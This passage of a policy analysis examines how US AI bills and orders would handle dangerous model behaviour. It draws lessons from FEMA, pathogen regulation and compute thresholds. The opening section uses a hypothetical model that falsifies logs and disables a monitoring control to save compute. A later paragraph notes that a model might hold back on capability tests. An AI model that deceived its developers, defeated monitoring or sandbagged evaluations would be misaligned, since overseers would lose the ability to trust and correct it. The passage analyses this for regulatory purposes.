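| FRONTIER Act (July) | If it is a loss of control, or if it meets nearly the same test as in California | If so, report within 72 hours | Review the report; suspend the model only if catastrophic risk is imminent |

S.5616 might not cover the event, for two reasons. The Senate bill applies only to models "accessible to users in the United States", which may not include a company's own engineers, and the review begins only when the company wants to release the model. The office could then demand any materials it thought necessary and might discover the false logs, but it could block the release only for one of the bill's five risks.

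Whether Executive Order 14409 covers a model depends on how well the model can hack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the NSA director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. A model that lies to its developer but hacks poorly would not be covered. If it hacked well and the developer submitted it voluntarily, testers would still mainly measure its hacking ability.

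Under SB 53, the developer first decides whether an incident has made a catastrophe more likely. If a model defeated monitoring to save a few minutes of computing time, the company could reasonably decide that it had not. It could also reasonably decide that it had, because a model that defeats monitoring once may do so again when the stakes are higher. Even if the company files no incident report, the event might appear in its regular summary of risks from internal use.

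The event might also count as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, which does not define the term. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets it as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. The model here did not break out, but it did disable a control, so a court might eventually have to decide whether the term applies.

S.5616, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would not apply if the company had used only 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train an equally capable model. If the deception had happened in a test designed to provoke it, neither SB 53's deception clause nor the FRONTIER Act's would cover it. Under any of the five, officials are unlikely to hear of a deception that succeeds. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, for example, begin only when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred.

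### FEMA before and after Katrina

Older agencies are a better test of the effect of wording, because their statutes have been in force during real disasters. In 2003 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) became part of the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had created in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Homeland Security Act put terrorism first in the department's mission. Congress also tried to protect FEMA's other work by keeping its duty to prepare for "all hazards" and telling the department not to neglect functions unrelated to homeland security.

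Federal emergency funding and planning focused mostly on terrorism. In July 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that almost three of every four grant dollars for first responders that year went through programs explicitly focused on terrorism. Twelve of the government's fifteen planning scenarios were attacks. Officials knew about the danger from hurricanes. In 2004 FEMA ran an exercise in which a fictional storm flooded New Orleans, but planners had not finished the follow-up work when Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005. The storm killed more than 1,300 people, and food, water and buses reached many survivors days late.

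The terrorism mandate explains only part of this failure. The levees broke, state and city officials evacuated too few people, and FEMA's director had little background in disasters. FEMA had also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was an independent agency.

In 2006 Congress left FEMA in the Department of Homeland Security but replaced the general instruction against neglect with specific rules. The Secretary may not substantially reduce FEMA's functions or divert its resources to other parts of the department. FEMA regained its preparedness work, and its administrator must have experience in emergency management. Outsiders can check these rules more easily than the general instruction, but the rules can still fail. In May 2025 the Trump administration put David Richardson, who had no background in managing disasters, in charge of FEMA without formally making him administrator.

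For AI, the comparison suggests that adding "loss of control" to the mission of an office designed to stop foreign hackers would achieve little by itself. The office would also need a budget line for the subject, tests of how models behave when nobody is attacking them, and a requirement that its director have experience beyond national security.

### The pathogen list and synthetic DNA

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist, bought plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Congress responded the next year by ordering the government to list dangerous pathogens and toxins and to regulate their transfer. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possesses or uses a listed pathogen or toxin and required officials to review the list at least every two years.

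The government has updated the list well for new organisms. When scientists announced in October 2005 that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, the government added it that month. But the list does not cover new ways of obtaining old organisms. In 2002 researchers reported making poliovirus from pieces of DNA they had ordered. In 2018 a Canadian team described making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in a similar way.

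The rules cover genetic material that can produce a listed virus, but generally not the short pieces from which a skilled person could assemble it. The law regulates people who hold, use or transfer listed agents, and a company that sells these pieces usually does none of those things. Since 2010 the government has therefore asked DNA sellers to screen their orders voluntarily. Biden's 2023 AI order led to a requirement that federally funded researchers buy from sellers who screen, but in May 2025 Trump ordered that the policy be replaced.

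AI has made even the names on the list less useful. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of the new versions. Updated software caught most of them, but sellers had no general legal duty to use it.

The required reviews kept the list of organisms current, but they could not make DNA sellers responsible for screening because the statute gave officials no power over those companies. An AI law with a list of dangerous capabilities could have the same problem. The agency might add new capabilities every two years and still have no authority over a company that modifies someone else's model.

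### The compute threshold since 2023

The most familiar number in AI bills, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, shows how early wording can spread. Biden's executive order set it provisionally in October 2023, when no publicly known model had reached that level. Epoch AI put GPT-4, then the best known, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵. The Commerce Department was supposed to replace the figure with better technical conditions but never finished its rule, and other drafters kept the number.

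| Date | Text | Threshold | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's AI order | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | Commerce, in either direction |
| September 2024 | California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ and over $100 million in training costs | State officials |
| December 2024 | S.5616 | 10²⁶ | Congress, after recommendations every two years |
| January 2025 | Export rule on model weights (abandoned that May) | 10²⁶ | Commerce |
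| September 2025 | California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| September 2025 | Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | 10²⁶ | Energy proposes, Congress approves |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | None; a classified hacking test | NSA and other agencies |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Commerce, but only upward |

Using the same number in several laws is convenient for companies, which can do one calculation for all of them. But nobody in Congress or the states had shown that danger begins at 10²⁶. The European Union chose 10²⁵ for its similar category, and its executive, the European Commission, has the power to change that figure.

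The House text of the FRONTIER Act tells the Under Secretary to set the thresholds so that they include models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that do not, but it allows the Under Secretary only to "increase" the thresholds. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations turned out to help amateurs make a pathogen, the Under Secretary would be instructed to lower the threshold but have no power to do so. A court would almost certainly enforce the word "increase".

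King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, wants Commerce to be able to raise or lower the threshold. King also proposes a second test that would cover any model that scores high enough on official benchmarks for dangerous abilities, however little computation it used. Benchmarks measure danger more directly than computation does, but a developer learns a model's score only after training. The score could also understate the model's abilities if the developer or the model itself held back on the test. Using both measures would partly address each problem.

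### Delegated definitions, deadlines, sunsets and reviews

Congress can also leave a definition to the agency. Under the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a House bill, the Secretary of Commerce would consult outside experts and issue rules that set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Courts respect this kind of express delegation under *Loper Bright*. The Secretary could include a small biological model or a newly discovered kind of deception without asking Congress. But until the Secretary issued the rules, developers would not know whether the law applied to them.

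Deadlines limit that wait. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for each of three sets of rules, on safety frameworks, on licensing auditors, and on which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties. If the office gave the public 60 days to comment, it would have about four months to hire staff, write the proposals, answer the comments and publish final rules. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department only 90 days from enactment to start testing, according to Biometric Update.

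Agencies often miss deadlines set by law. In March 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, but Khan noted in June 2026 that the government still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. A court can order a late agency to act, but it cannot supply experts the agency lacks.

A sunset, or expiry date, makes Congress reconsider a law. Its effect depends on who gains if the law lapses. The three-year limit on preemption in the June draft would have given states their powers back if Congress did nothing. An expiry date on a testing program favors the program's opponents, who only have to wait. A 2015 law encouraging companies to share information about cyberattacks had wide support, but it lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025 because Congress missed the date during a government shutdown.

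The FRONTIER Act would also make emergency orders expire after a short time. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary would have to lift an order once the risk had passed and report to Congress twice a year. These limits suit a power that officials should use rarely.

Required reviews are the mildest device for revision, and their value depends on what the reviewer may do afterward. Under S.5616, the office could have reported new risks to Congress but could not have acted on them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to review the rules on safety frameworks every year and could change them. The Under Secretary would also have to publish a decision, with reasons, every two years on whether to raise the compute threshold.

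The bill also subjects private auditors to a kind of review. Each would have to explain how its methods will keep pace with the technology, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke its license if technical change made those methods obsolete. King considers this the bill's greatest strength, because experts could update their tests without changing the statute. However, the auditors could not extend their assessments to bias, because the bill limits their task to catastrophic risk.

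### The case against wide delegation

One objection to flexible laws is that companies cannot plan around them. A developer starting a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars wants to know which rules will apply when it ends. If a threshold is lowered halfway through, the company could face an audit it had not budgeted for. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by delaying any threshold change for at least 180 days and applying it only to later obligations. But a long delay would defeat the purpose of a flexible law if the new danger were already spreading.

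Another risk is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Khan writes that "adaptive" standards are also "discretionary", and that an agency that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. In frontier AI that party is usually a developer. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and the government needs their models, methods and often their former employees to design its tests. Public notice and comment reduce this risk by letting outsiders see a proposed change and object, but they also slow down the revisions that made delegation attractive.

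Secrecy makes regulatory capture harder to detect. The Federation of American Scientists commentary proposes that research centers working under contract for the Defense Department check the NSA's hacking tests, because those centers don't depend on AI developers for money. It also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. Neither change would reveal the tests.

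Political reversal is the most serious objection, because the Trump administration has already rewritten CAISI's aims and ordered cuts to NIST's framework. Bullock supports broad rulemaking but concedes that its value depends on the people in charge, and notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary who shared those doubts could raise the compute threshold a hundredfold, to 10²⁸, exempting most or all of the industry. Opponents could cite the Act's instruction to include dangerous models in court, but they would first have to show that the change had injured them.

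Congress could reduce this risk by letting an agency add threats to a list but not remove them, or by letting it lower a threshold by rule but leaving any increase to Congress. The 2020 act does something similar for NIST, which may add subjects to its framework but must keep fairness and bias. Developers would object that the agency could only make the rules stricter, and small companies might eventually fall under rules meant for the largest. The FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach, which protects small companies but leaves every new danger below the threshold for a later Congress to address.
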